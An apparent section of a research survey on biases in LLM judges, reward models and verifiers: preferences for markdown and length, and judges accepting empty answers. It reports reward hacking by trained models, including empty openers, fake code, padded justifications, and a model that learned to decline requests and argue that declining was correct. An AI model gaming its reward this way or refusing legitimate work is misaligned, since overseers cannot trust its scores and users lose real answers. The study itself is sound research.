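Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass and write no explanation. At the median they cost 37 times less per verdict than the 2026 language models, which matters when there are thousands of candidates to judge. All eight had a position bias, with an excess between 8 and 24 per 100. They were also more easily swayed by a line claiming that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. The line changed 26 or 27 verdicts per 100 for two models built on Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 6 for Qwen itself.

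On about a fifth of the prompts, changes to tone, citations, order and claimed majorities shifted the median decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict. This is harmless if a system uses only the verdict, but it can matter a great deal in best-of-N, where a small difference in score decides which candidate wins.

### Markdown, length and reward models

CALM has no test of layout. In *Judging the Judges* (April 2026), Soumik had judges choose between an answer in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type, and the same content in plain prose. The judges could declare a tie, which an unbiased judge would always have done. Each judge's score was the share of pairs on which it chose markdown minus the share on which it chose plain prose. Each pair in a second set consisted of an answer and a longer version that was mostly filler.

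| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown might simply be easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. With so few pairs, chance could explain the gap between 57% and 73%, but almost certainly not the gap between 57% and 97%.

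Three of the five judges preferred the longer answer, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. But all five chose a complete answer over one cut to about 40% of its length in 88% to 100% of cases, so even the judges that preferred longer answers were responding partly to content.

Neither study included reward models. JudgeBiasBench, published in March in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), covers seven of them and eleven LLM judges. It uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. For the tests of style, a language model removes a feature from the preferred answer and adds it to the rejected one. The benchmark measures how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts become wrong.

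Attractive formatting reversed between 20% and 50% of the reward models' correct verdicts. For three of the stronger LLM judges, it reversed 22% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 18% (DeepSeek-R1) and 14% (o4-mini). Emotional tone reversed far fewer, 5% to 15% for the reward models and 6% to 8% for the same three judges. Reward models have no position bias because they score each answer separately.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs predicted these sensitivities poorly. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the human preference on 83.1% and 83.0% of the original pairs. Averaged over the biases that apply to reward models, the cues reversed 23.3% of the first model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the second's.

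Stating the writer's gender or race at the start of the preferred answer also reversed many of the reward models' verdicts, up to 55% in one case. The reversals may have been caused by the identity or merely by an odd opening sentence. Lukassen and colleagues used a neutral note, "software engineer", as a control, and notes about identity changed no more verdicts than it did.

Accidental flaws in the writing seem to matter less, at least with a strong judge. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked judges which of two people a passage supported, then added typos, informal spelling or missing punctuation. At a realistic level of noise, GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B between 4% and 12%. People can also manipulate judges by adding phrases crafted to raise an answer's score.

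### Why the studies rank the biases differently

Tone has the largest effect in the work of Lukassen and colleagues but one of the smaller effects in JudgeBiasBench, probably mainly because of which answer has the tone. JudgeBiasBench adds an emotional tone to the worse answer. When Lukassen and colleagues did the same, almost nothing changed. They found a large effect only when the better answer had the tone.

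Markdown dominates Soumik's results partly because the answers in each pair have identical content. Even a slight preference for markdown can then decide every verdict, though it may change few of them when one answer is clearly better. A score of +0.76 therefore does not mean that markdown would lead the judge to choose a wrong answer three quarters of the time.

The measured position bias depends on the age of the judge and how the bias is counted. Soumik showed all five models two identical answers, allowed ties, and found a bias of at most 0.04 in each. In JudgeBiasBench, putting the worse answer first reversed 53% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts and 46% of those of Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, but fewer than 10% of those of the three stronger judges.

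JudgeBiasBench also does not subtract the verdicts that change for unrelated reasons. Its main measure counts only correct verdicts that become wrong, so a judge whose verdicts changed at random in both directions would appear biased. For example, the cues turned 288 of the second Llama-based reward model's correct verdicts wrong, but they also turned 243 wrong ones correct, a net loss of only 1.5% of all pairs. For another reward model the counts were 639 and 182, so the cues almost certainly made it favour the worse answers.

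### When the better-looking answer is wrong

So far, few of these tests have included a wrong answer. In the tone and padding tests, both answers reach the correct result. Soumik's markdown pairs have the same content, and JudgeBiasBench relies on human preferences. If a system has to submit only a number, choosing the tidier of two correct solutions doesn't change what it submits. A changed verdict shows that style can affect the judgment, but not that it would outweigh an error.

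Some newer tests deliberately give the wrong answer the attractive style. In one pair from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the correct answer says that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death, while the wrong one calls it "an indisputable fact" that they keep growing.

RM-Bench, a set of about 1,330 test cases for reward models, varies style more systematically. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), each case has a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt, both written in three styles: short, long, and long with markdown. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in three "hard" comparisons, the correct answer does in three "easy" ones, and the styles match in the other three. In the divisibility example, candidate 3 gives 83 under tidy headings and candidate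 10 gives 51 in a single line, so comparing them would be a hard case.

A reward model that always chose the more elaborate answer, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the matched ones and 0% on the hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as if it had guessed every time. An average of 80% could come from 80% on each group, or from 95% on the easy group, 85% on the matched group and 60% on the hard group, so developers who worry about style should check the score on the hard group separately.

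JudgeBench tests correctness more directly. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), it has 350 pairs of answers written by GPT-4o and 270 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Because the same model wrote both answers, their styles probably differ little, and the judge has to find the error.

Scores on JudgeBench have risen quickly. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (March 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the best reward models score about 64%. In *JudgeProfile* (September 2026), six recent open-weight judges, including Kimi-K3 and Gemma-4-31B, scored above 75% on JudgeBench and at least 78% on RM-Bench in both reported conditions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse on both benchmarks in at least one condition. Current judges are clearly better at spotting errors than those of 2024, but a high JudgeBench score does not show that they would reject a well-presented wrong answer.

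The hard comparisons in RM-Bench force an elaborate style onto wrong answers, so even they do not measure how often style makes a real system submit a wrong answer instead of a correct one. The candidates in a real batch come from one model and may all look much alike. Few would sound angry, but many would differ in length and layout. The harm from style depends on whether the wrong candidates tend to look better. They may even look worse, as in the programming tests where wrong programs that passed followed style instructions less often than correct ones.

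### Where the preferences come from

One common explanation is the data used to train reward models. The models learn from choices between pairs of answers, and people make many of those choices. If people tend to choose longer and more polished answers, perhaps because these are often more complete, a reward model can predict their choices partly from length and polish. It will then raise an answer's score for those features even when the answer contains a mistake.

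An experiment by Zhou, Huang and colleagues supports part of this account. They trained a reward model on ordinary preference data, then trained another in the same way after adding answers that contained subtle errors and an attractive cue. Cues reversed 33.3% of the first model's correct verdicts and 14.4% of the second's, so the content of the training pairs affects the preference. The experiment does not show that human taste created the preference, and the researchers suspect that some of it comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text.

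In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (July 2026) had seven language models score answers one at a time from 1 to 10, with and without cues. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B), while favourable cues raised it by at most 0.24. This larger effect of unfavourable cues fits the penalties that Lukassen and colleagues found.

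The effects varied widely between cues. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered its score by 1.56 points, and a claim that someone had carefully revised the answer raised it by about 0.8. An unfavourable change of tone lowered it by only 0.07. Human raters had confirmed that this study's rewrites preserved answer quality, so the small effect of tone adds to the suspicion that CALM's emotional rewrites changed more than tone. However, a weaker model scoring one answer at a time may also react differently from a 2026 model comparing two.

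To find out what a cue does inside a judge, Xu and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

1. They recorded the judge's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, once for the original answer and once for the version with the cue.
2. They subtracted the first vector from the second and combined the differences from many answers into a single direction for that cue.
3. They added this direction to the hidden state while the judge was scoring an unaltered answer, or subtracted it while the judge was scoring an altered one.

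For the unfavourable cues tested, adding the cue's direction lowered the scores of unaltered answers, and subtracting it brought the scores of altered answers back to near their original level. A random vector of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had less than half the effect, so the cues do not all act through one general signal for low quality.

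These interventions show that the directions can cause biased scores, but not that biased scores always arise through them. They also don't show how the judge acquired the directions in training. Still, the directions can help predict when a cue will lower a score. On three benchmarks not used to fit the directions, a simple predictor based on them ranked a case where a cue would lower the score above one where it would not 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text.

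### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore style. The prompt in the CALM tests includes an instruction to disregard order, length and the names of the assistants. The 2026 judges penalised padding anyway, and all eight typed decision models still had a position bias. Lukassen and colleagues did not run the same tests without the instruction, so the instruction may have helped somewhat.

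Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict worked somewhat better. In Soumik's tests, this lowered the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. It also raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer has superficially appealing features. But adding a scoring rubric and a second call with the answers in swapped order left Claude's markdown score at 0.73, so a longer procedure does not necessarily reduce the bias.

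Asking a judge in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes position bias, since each answer appears once in each place. When judges give only a verdict, developers often declare a tie if the two calls disagree. That lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar from 73% to 62%, because every pair had a better answer and a tie counted as a mistake. The second call may not be worth making for the 2026 judges, which have little position bias left.

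Length control corrects the results after the judge has given its verdicts, usually by adjusting a model's win rate (the share of comparisons it wins) for the length of its answers. This can make a ranking of models fairer, but it does not determine which of ten candidate answers to submit. The correction also has to fit the judge. One designed for Llama 3.3-70B, which rewards length, would worsen the bias of Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly penalises length. For layout, Soumik recommends but does not test a simpler option, which is to give all answers the same format before the judge reads them.

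Training can change which answers a judge prefers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained judges to choose a good answer over flawed ones with attractive cues, and compared these judges with others trained on ordinary data.

| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed by cues | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% → 12.2% | 69.8% → 71.3% | 60.9% → 58.3% |
| Reward model, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% → 9.3% | 67.3% → 70.1% | 60.6% → 56.6% |
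| LLM judge, Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% → 10.8% | 61.8% → 59.3% | 53.4% → 49.7% |

Sensitivity to the cues fell by about half or more, but the judges did not become consistently better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The reward models gained slightly on RM-Bench, and all three judges lost a few points on JudgeBench. The losses may be due to chance or to another change in the training method. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues added the new data to the Qwen reward model's training but kept the usual method, its JudgeBench score rose to 63.1%.

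The accuracy figures on JudgeBiasBench suggest another problem. The trained Llama reward model was right on 77.2% of the original pairs and 83.7% of the pairs with cues, but a judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. Most likely, the model had learned to treat the cues as signs of a bad answer, since they accompanied answers with errors in its training data. Such a model would lower candidate 3's score for its tidy headings, but it might also lower the score of a correct solution with the same layout. The benchmark cannot detect this mistake, because its style tests put the attractive feature on the worse answer.

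## Judges that accept empty answers, and models trained against them

The answers in the style experiments still had some content, but some judges also accept responses with none, such as a lone colon or the word "Solution", even when their prompt includes the correct answer. A model rarely writes such a response by default, but it can learn to if it is trained with the judge's verdicts as its reward.

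### A training run that stopped answering questions

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on about 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge compared each response with the reference answer, and the smaller model was rewarded for each match the judge reported. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained model's responses were only "Thought Process:", and the rest were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

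To test whether other judges had the same flaw, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten fixed responses to each of the 18,252 questions in five test sets. The ten were a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openers, and the word "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is an error and nobody has to label the data. The table shows how often each judge accepted the response it accepted most often.

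| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR (general questions) | NaturalReasoning (general questions) | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80% | 83% | 89% | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71% | 73% | 91% | 89% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 23% | 25% | 31% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 41% | 54% | 43% | 15% |
| o1 | 3% | 14% | 37% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4% | 11% | 15% | 58% | 56% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 27% | 29% | 53% | 67% | 87% |

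A judge that looks safe on one benchmark can fail on another. Claude 4 did much better than GPT-4o on general questions but worse on MATH, where it accepted a blank space 58% of the time. Average acceptance rates over all ten responses and five benchmarks are lower for GPT-4o (15%) and Claude 4 (12%), but LLaMA3-70B still averages 81%. For training, the worst case matters more than the average, because a model can learn to give only the one response that the judge accepts.

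Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer empty answers. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on real answers barely agreed with human ones. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models offered the best balance, and errors rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference with its own solution, ignoring the response. Removing the question from the prompt gave this idea some support, cutting the 72-billion-parameter judge's average error from 88% to zero on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers agree, the error fell only from 62% to 50%.

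Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed effects. The 72-billion-parameter judge's average error on Multi-subject RLVR fell from 51% to 5%, but the 7-billion-parameter judge's average error on GSM8K rose from 13% to 88%. Zhao and colleagues introduced the reasoning and the vote together, so we can't tell which caused the changes.

### Training a judge on truncated answers

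To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained judges on examples of empty answers. They started with 160,000 graded responses that another group had released. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled that sentence incorrect. A typical example is a statement that we need to find two sets and their intersection. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data and called the results Master-RM.

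The 7-billion-parameter version accepted the ten test responses 0.1% of the time on average, and no single response more than 2.9% of the time on any benchmark. It also graded ordinary answers correctly 94% of the time on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that have a reference answer, compared with 89% for the same model before fine-tuning.

Most of the improvement, however, came from ordinary training in comparing answers with references. Before any fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted empty answers 12.6% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on only the original 160,000 examples reduced this to 1.1%. Adding the 20,000 truncated answers lowered the average to 0.1%, and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%.

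None of the ten empty test responses was in the training data, and a lone comma looks nothing like a truncated sentence, so the judge learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. But although the experiment covers thousands of questions, it tests only ten of the many empty responses a model might write. When Zhao and colleagues tried six more phrases resembling the English openers on GPT-4o, it accepted one of them for half of the GSM8K questions. They do not report the same test for Master-RM. They also did not test phrases that come at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result.

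Training a model against Master-RM would be a harder test, because training would reinforce any empty answer that the judge still accepted. The paper reports no such run. A low error rate on a fixed list doesn't show how well any judge would perform under such training, and this includes verifiers designed to identify invalid responses, such as *CompassVerifier* (2025).

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

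In mathematics, developers often avoid LLM judges and have a program compare the final answer with the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three such rule-based verifiers. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more on harder problems. A rule may not match "180 minutes" with "3 hours", for example. The verifiers also rejected a larger share of correct answers when a stronger model had written them.

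A natural fix is to have a language model recheck the answers that the rules reject. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using several versions of this combined check as the reward. The precision and recall figures in the table cover only answers that the rules rejected. Precision is the share of answers accepted by the second checker that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that it accepted.

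| Reward | Precision and recall of the second checker | Best average accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | none | 55.0% |
| Rules, then a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model | 68%, 49% | 57.3% |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned to verify | 73%, 62% | 55.6% |

The fine-tuned checker was better on both measures, but the model trained against it eventually began submitting single symbols or long stretches of gibberish instead of doing mathematics. After about 450 iterations, the model's reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o, which Huang, Zeng and colleagues used as an independent grader, found fewer and fewer correct answers.

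Huang, Zeng and colleagues then tried 13 types of empty or deceptive answer on a range of verifiers. The fine-tuned checker accepted lone symbols 30% of the time. The original accepted them 24% of the time, yet it had caused no trouble in training. The researchers suspect that the model they trained was too weak to find the original checker's flaws.

xVerify, which states a verdict without writing any reasoning first, accepted almost none of these answers. When they trained a model against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades. They recommend verifiers of this kind, and the result is encouraging, but xVerify also had different training data from the others, so the missing reasoning may not be the reason.

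Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers 67% of the time on average in Zhao and colleagues' study, but deceptive answers only about 1% of the time in Huang, Zeng and colleagues' study. The questions and responses also differed, but the prompts most likely explain the gap. Huang, Zeng and colleagues' prompt for general-purpose judges omitted the question and included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. A judge's acceptance rate may therefore be very different with another prompt.

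### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, better explain why models exploit some flaws and not others. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it, so the paper defines a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the model writes it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded copies per step.

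In one of their runs, the model produced a bare claim of authority ("my analysis shows the answer is correct", in effect) in 2.13% of its responses, and the judge accepted that claim 61% of the time. The model produced a second pattern, an assertion that some theorem proves the answer, in only 0.59% of responses, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time. Each step had 256 responses, so the exposures were

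256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 and 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4.

Lyu and colleagues predicted that the first pattern would take over at around step 82, and probably between steps 44 and 153. It took over at step 60. A developer who had audited only the judge would have worried about the second pattern instead.

In their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues used seven judges across 36 runs, each of which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 300 steps on mathematics problems. The model almost never wrote empty answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 types of empty answer they looked for. They therefore planted these types in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples in an earlier round of fine-tuning, and rotated the rates between runs so that they did not depend on what the judges accepted. Three control runs had no planted types.

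Models exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The pattern the model exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in 6, and the highest production rate in 2. Acceptance rates are still useful for distinguishing patterns that models exploited from those they did not. Between an exploited pattern and an unexploited one, the exploited pattern had the higher exposure 97% of the time and the higher acceptance rate 94% of the time.

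The experiment also included the two checkers that Huang, Zeng and colleagues had compared. On a balanced set of the model's own answers, the fine-tuned checker was right 97.9% of the time and the original 93.3%. On hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned checker in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned checker accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, and the original on 13%. Those errors were too rare in ordinary answers to affect the fine-tuned checker's accuracy.

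All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. The training method scores each response by subtracting the average reward for that question's group of responses and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If an empty answer is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, it scores about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, the same empty answer scores about 0.5. So on easy problems, an empty answer earns little more than a real attempt. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, which may have contributed.

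Exposure predicts only which pattern comes first. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the first one. Blocking a known exploit delayed the takeover only slightly. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the original pattern, and another pattern took over just 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

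The main reservation about these results is that the patterns were planted. In most runs, empty answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which no sensible developer would allow. Six other runs used only two patterns and 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again predicted the first winner every time. In the control runs, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. But the 7-billion-parameter models in the two earlier studies found empty answers without any planting, so a larger model or a longer run may be enough for exploitation to appear on its own.

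Newer judges also accept fewer of these patterns. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 test responses, a lone symbol, but accepted it on 85% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no test response on more than 1.5% of problems, and Lyu and colleagues did not train a model against it because the expected exposure was so low.

### Choosing from a fixed batch

An empty answer is much less dangerous when a system only chooses among candidates, because it has to turn up by chance and choosing it does not change what the model writes next. At the natural rate in Lyu and colleagues' sample, about 1 in 9,200, a batch of 100 candidates has a 1% chance of containing one, and a batch of 1,000 has a 10% chance. The system picks it only if the verifier scores it above every real answer. The risk grows with batch size, as it does for any rare answer that a verifier overrates.

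Each reward a pattern earns during training makes the next one more likely. In the main experiment, a pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time it took over.

The high acceptance rates also come from reference-based judges, which developers use for grading and training. These rates do not measure how often a judge without the reference would select an empty answer from a batch.

A judge's overall accuracy on stored answers can mislead when choosing among candidates. It is also a poor guide to training, because the stored answers may not resemble those a model produces when trained against the judge. If a judge accepted all 19 empty answers in Lyu and colleagues' sample, its accuracy on the whole sample would drop by about 0.01 percentage points. The judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed training run scores 94% on VerifyBench.

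### Errors that slow training and errors that ruin it

Some verifier errors do little lasting harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, a task for which a program can always compute the right answer. They introduced one kind of error into the verifier at a time.

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
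| Rejects correct answers written in English | Slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Accuracy levels off early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to near zero |

The last two errors are equally crude, but they encouraged different habits. The model earned the first reward by opening with "Certainly" and then mostly doing the sum properly, and the second by writing imitation program code and making up the output. How often the rewarded pattern appeared at the start of training also mattered, which fits Lyu and colleagues' results. A verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse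 results.

Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step largely prevented accuracy from levelling off. However, preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, which would save a developer little.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, also used a task with exact answers. They trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. One verifier checked only that the cited reasons were sufficient to justify the decision, so adding irrelevant ones did not lower the score. The models learned to cite about eight features when three were enough. That verifier's score reached 0.94 while the exact score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training against an LLM judge did no harm in the same experiment, so a fallible judge does not always lead to exploitation.

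Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure, but not how large the damage would be, by testing the verifier on prepared explanations and running a short pilot to see how often the reward was already at its maximum. Their audit takes less work than measuring exposure for every known pattern and doesn't require a list of patterns, but it doesn't identify which exploit to expect.

### Partial credit and persuasive text

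In medicine and science, models exploit judges more often with partly right answers than with empty ones, which are easy to spot once someone looks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one. At regular intervals, they asked three stronger models whether the response met the criteria that the judge had newly credited.

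With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges wrongly credited responses that met half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or were merely on the right topic. Before training, the stronger judge had also agreed with the three models more often, 92% of the time on medical questions compared with 83%. So a judge's accuracy on stored answers can give some indication of how reliable it will be during training, when the gap between judges is large and their errors are ordinary.

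These cases are hard to study because several biases act at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore provides a test environment that adds known biases to the judge, so researchers can see when a model begins to exploit each one.

The usual safeguard is to check the results with a second, stronger judge, but this can fail. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, trained models against them, and scored the results with gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning, every model ended up with high scores from its own judge and poor ones from gpt-oss-120b, and using larger judges only delayed this.

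A Llama model trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to decline the user's request and add text arguing that declining was correct. Its responses earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well, so reasoning judges at first seemed to solve the problem, even though this one had agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less often on stored answers than a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the Llama model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues had already put rules against manipulative text in the judge's prompt, and adding more made no difference. They discovered the tactic by reading the model's responses, and found it in all of the roughly 100 they checked.

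## Verifiers that read the model's confidence or hidden states

As a language model writes, it computes a probability for every token and a hidden state at every layer. A verifier can use either as evidence, though neither appears in the finished answer. In most tests, this has improved on a plain majority vote by a few percentage points at best, and picking the highest-scoring candidate has often done worse than voting. Hidden states also seem unlikely to avoid the artifacts of text, because the model computes them from the text.

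### Confidence from token probabilities

The simplest confidence score multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If a model writes three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36. Longer answers have smaller products, so many methods average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. In this example, the average corresponds to a probability of about 0.71 per token.

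A high score means the model was likely to write that text, not that the text is right. In the divisibility example, the model gave a probability of 0.5 to the wrong step, "− 16", and 0.3 to the right one, "− 32". Ranking by confidence at that point therefore puts 67 above 51, as a majority vote would.

The probability of the final answer is even less useful when a model reasons first, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then. Althoubi cites Bahuguna's study of small models, which found that samples with a minority answer favored it by a median margin of 20.52 in log probability, or odds of about 800 million to one. The margin was about as large for samples that gave the majority answer.

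DeepConf, which Fu and colleagues introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), uses confidence to improve a vote. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, ran it in these steps:

1. Sample 128 traces, each consisting of the model's written reasoning and its answer.
2. Average the token confidence over the last 2,048 tokens of each trace.
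3. Discard the half of the traces with the lowest averages.
4. Hold a vote among the rest, weighting each one by its confidence.

This beat a plain vote for all three models they tried, on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, by 0.05 to 3.4 percentage points. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. In nine comparisons by Liang and colleagues, DeepConf beat the plain vote three times, tied twice and lost four times. All three wins came with the strongest model they tested, which fits their view that smaller models have less reliable probabilities.

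Submitting only the most confident trace worked much worse. Zhuang and colleagues found that with Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, this trace was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 46.7% for a trace picked at random and 66.5% for a plain vote.

### 280 attempts to improve a vote

Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting a vote over eight samples to see whether any improved it. Six used one signal each: the output of a small classifier reading a hidden state, the spread of the token probabilities, the log probability of the answer, the length of the trace, the agreement among samples, and the number of hedging words such as "maybe". The seventh combined all six. Each was tested with eight models on five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations.

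Some of 280 comparisons will look like successes by luck, so Althoubi applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. After the correction, none of the 280 showed a significant improvement over plain voting. Without it, only five passed the usual significance threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 that luck alone could produce.

The main reason is that weighting rarely changed the winner. The weighted and plain votes agreed on 98.5% of 65,576 decisions. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, for an overall gain of about 0.2 percentage points. A lead is hard to overturn. Of the ten candidates for the divisibility question, four give 67 and three give 51, so 51 can win only if its candidates' average weight is more than a third higher. With the reward-model scores as weights, 67 totals 2.83 and 51 totals 1.82.

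These results are good evidence against large gains but weak evidence against small ones. So few decisions changed that most comparisons had little chance of reaching significance even before the correction. Althoubi used only eight samples per problem and did not test discarding low-confidence traces, which DeepConf does.

In the combined formula for Qwen3-8B, the effect of the answer's log probability appeared to reverse. Its coefficient was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. With reasoning on and the other signals equal, the formula therefore rates a more confident answer as more likely to be wrong. But the coefficients come from a single fit with no margins of error, and both were negative for the 32-billion-parameter version. A negative coefficient in a combined formula also doesn't show that the signal would mislead if used alone.

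The spread of the token probabilities is a clearer example of an unstable signal. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, favoring answers with a low spread ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 80% of the time on AIME but only 39% of the time on MATH-500, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who had tested the signal only on AIME would have used it in the wrong direction on MATH-500.

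### How CLUE compares hidden states

CLUE, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, makes no use of token probabilities. It compares what happens to the hidden states during reasoning with what happened in earlier traces whose correctness is known:

1. Record the hidden state at every layer at the marker that opens the reasoning.
2. Record it again at the marker that closes the reasoning.
3. Subtract the opening state from the closing state.
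4. Average these differences over 10,000 correct traces, and separately over 10,000 wrong ones.
5. For a new trace, measure the distance from its difference to each of the two averages. Accept the trace if it is closer to the average for correct traces.

The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated at each layer and then averaged over the L layers:

d(A, B) = (1/L) Σ ‖a_l − b_l‖,

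where a_l and b_l are the vectors for layer l.

To choose among 64 candidates, CLUE ranks them by how close they are to the average for correct traces. It can then submit the top candidate or hold a majority vote among the top 4, 8 or 16.

In a made-up example, a model has one layer and two numbers in each hidden state. Two correct traces have differences of (2, 1) and (4, 1), which average (3, 1). Two wrong traces have differences of (5, 5) and (7, 5), which average (6, 5). The model writes three candidates for a new question, starting from the state (1, 2).

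| Candidate | State at the end | Difference | Distance to (3, 1) | Distance to (6, 5) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 5) | (3, 3) | 2.0 | 3.6 | accept |
| B | (6, 6) | (5, 4) | 3.6 | 1.4 | reject |
| C | (0, 0) | (−1, −2) | 5.0 | 9.9 | accept |

The ranking is A, B, C. B comes ahead of C even though CLUE rejects B and accepts C, because the ranking does not use the distance to the average for wrong traces. A vote among the top two would include B but not C.

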